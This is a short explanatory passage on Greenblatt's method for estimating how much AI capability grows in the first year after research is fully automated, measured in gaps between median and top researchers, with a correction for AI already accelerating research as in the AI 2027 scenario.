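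Greenblatt also proposes a method that doesn't require estimating compute and uses the gap between the median researcher at an AI company and the best few as a unit. Suppose AI takes two years to cross that gap, and that once AI does all the research, one calendar year brings five years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. AI would then improve by 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5 gaps, in that year. If the median researcher is 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the wider field and the best few are 4.5 above it, each gap is 3 standard deviations and the year adds 7.5. His median guess for the first year after full automation is a millionfold increase in effective compute, from which he gets a similar figure of 7.2.

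The method needs a correction if AI is already speeding up research while it crosses the gap. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, research has accelerated substantially by the time AI can outperform the best programmers, before it can take over research as a whole. Greenblatt gives an example in which AI crosses the gap during 2027, while progress is three times as fast as it would otherwise be. The gap then represents three years of ordinary progress rather than one, so five more years of ordinary progress equal only 1.7 gaps, or 5 standard deviations. Without the correction, a forecaster would count the acceleration twice and predict five gaps, or 15 standard deviations.
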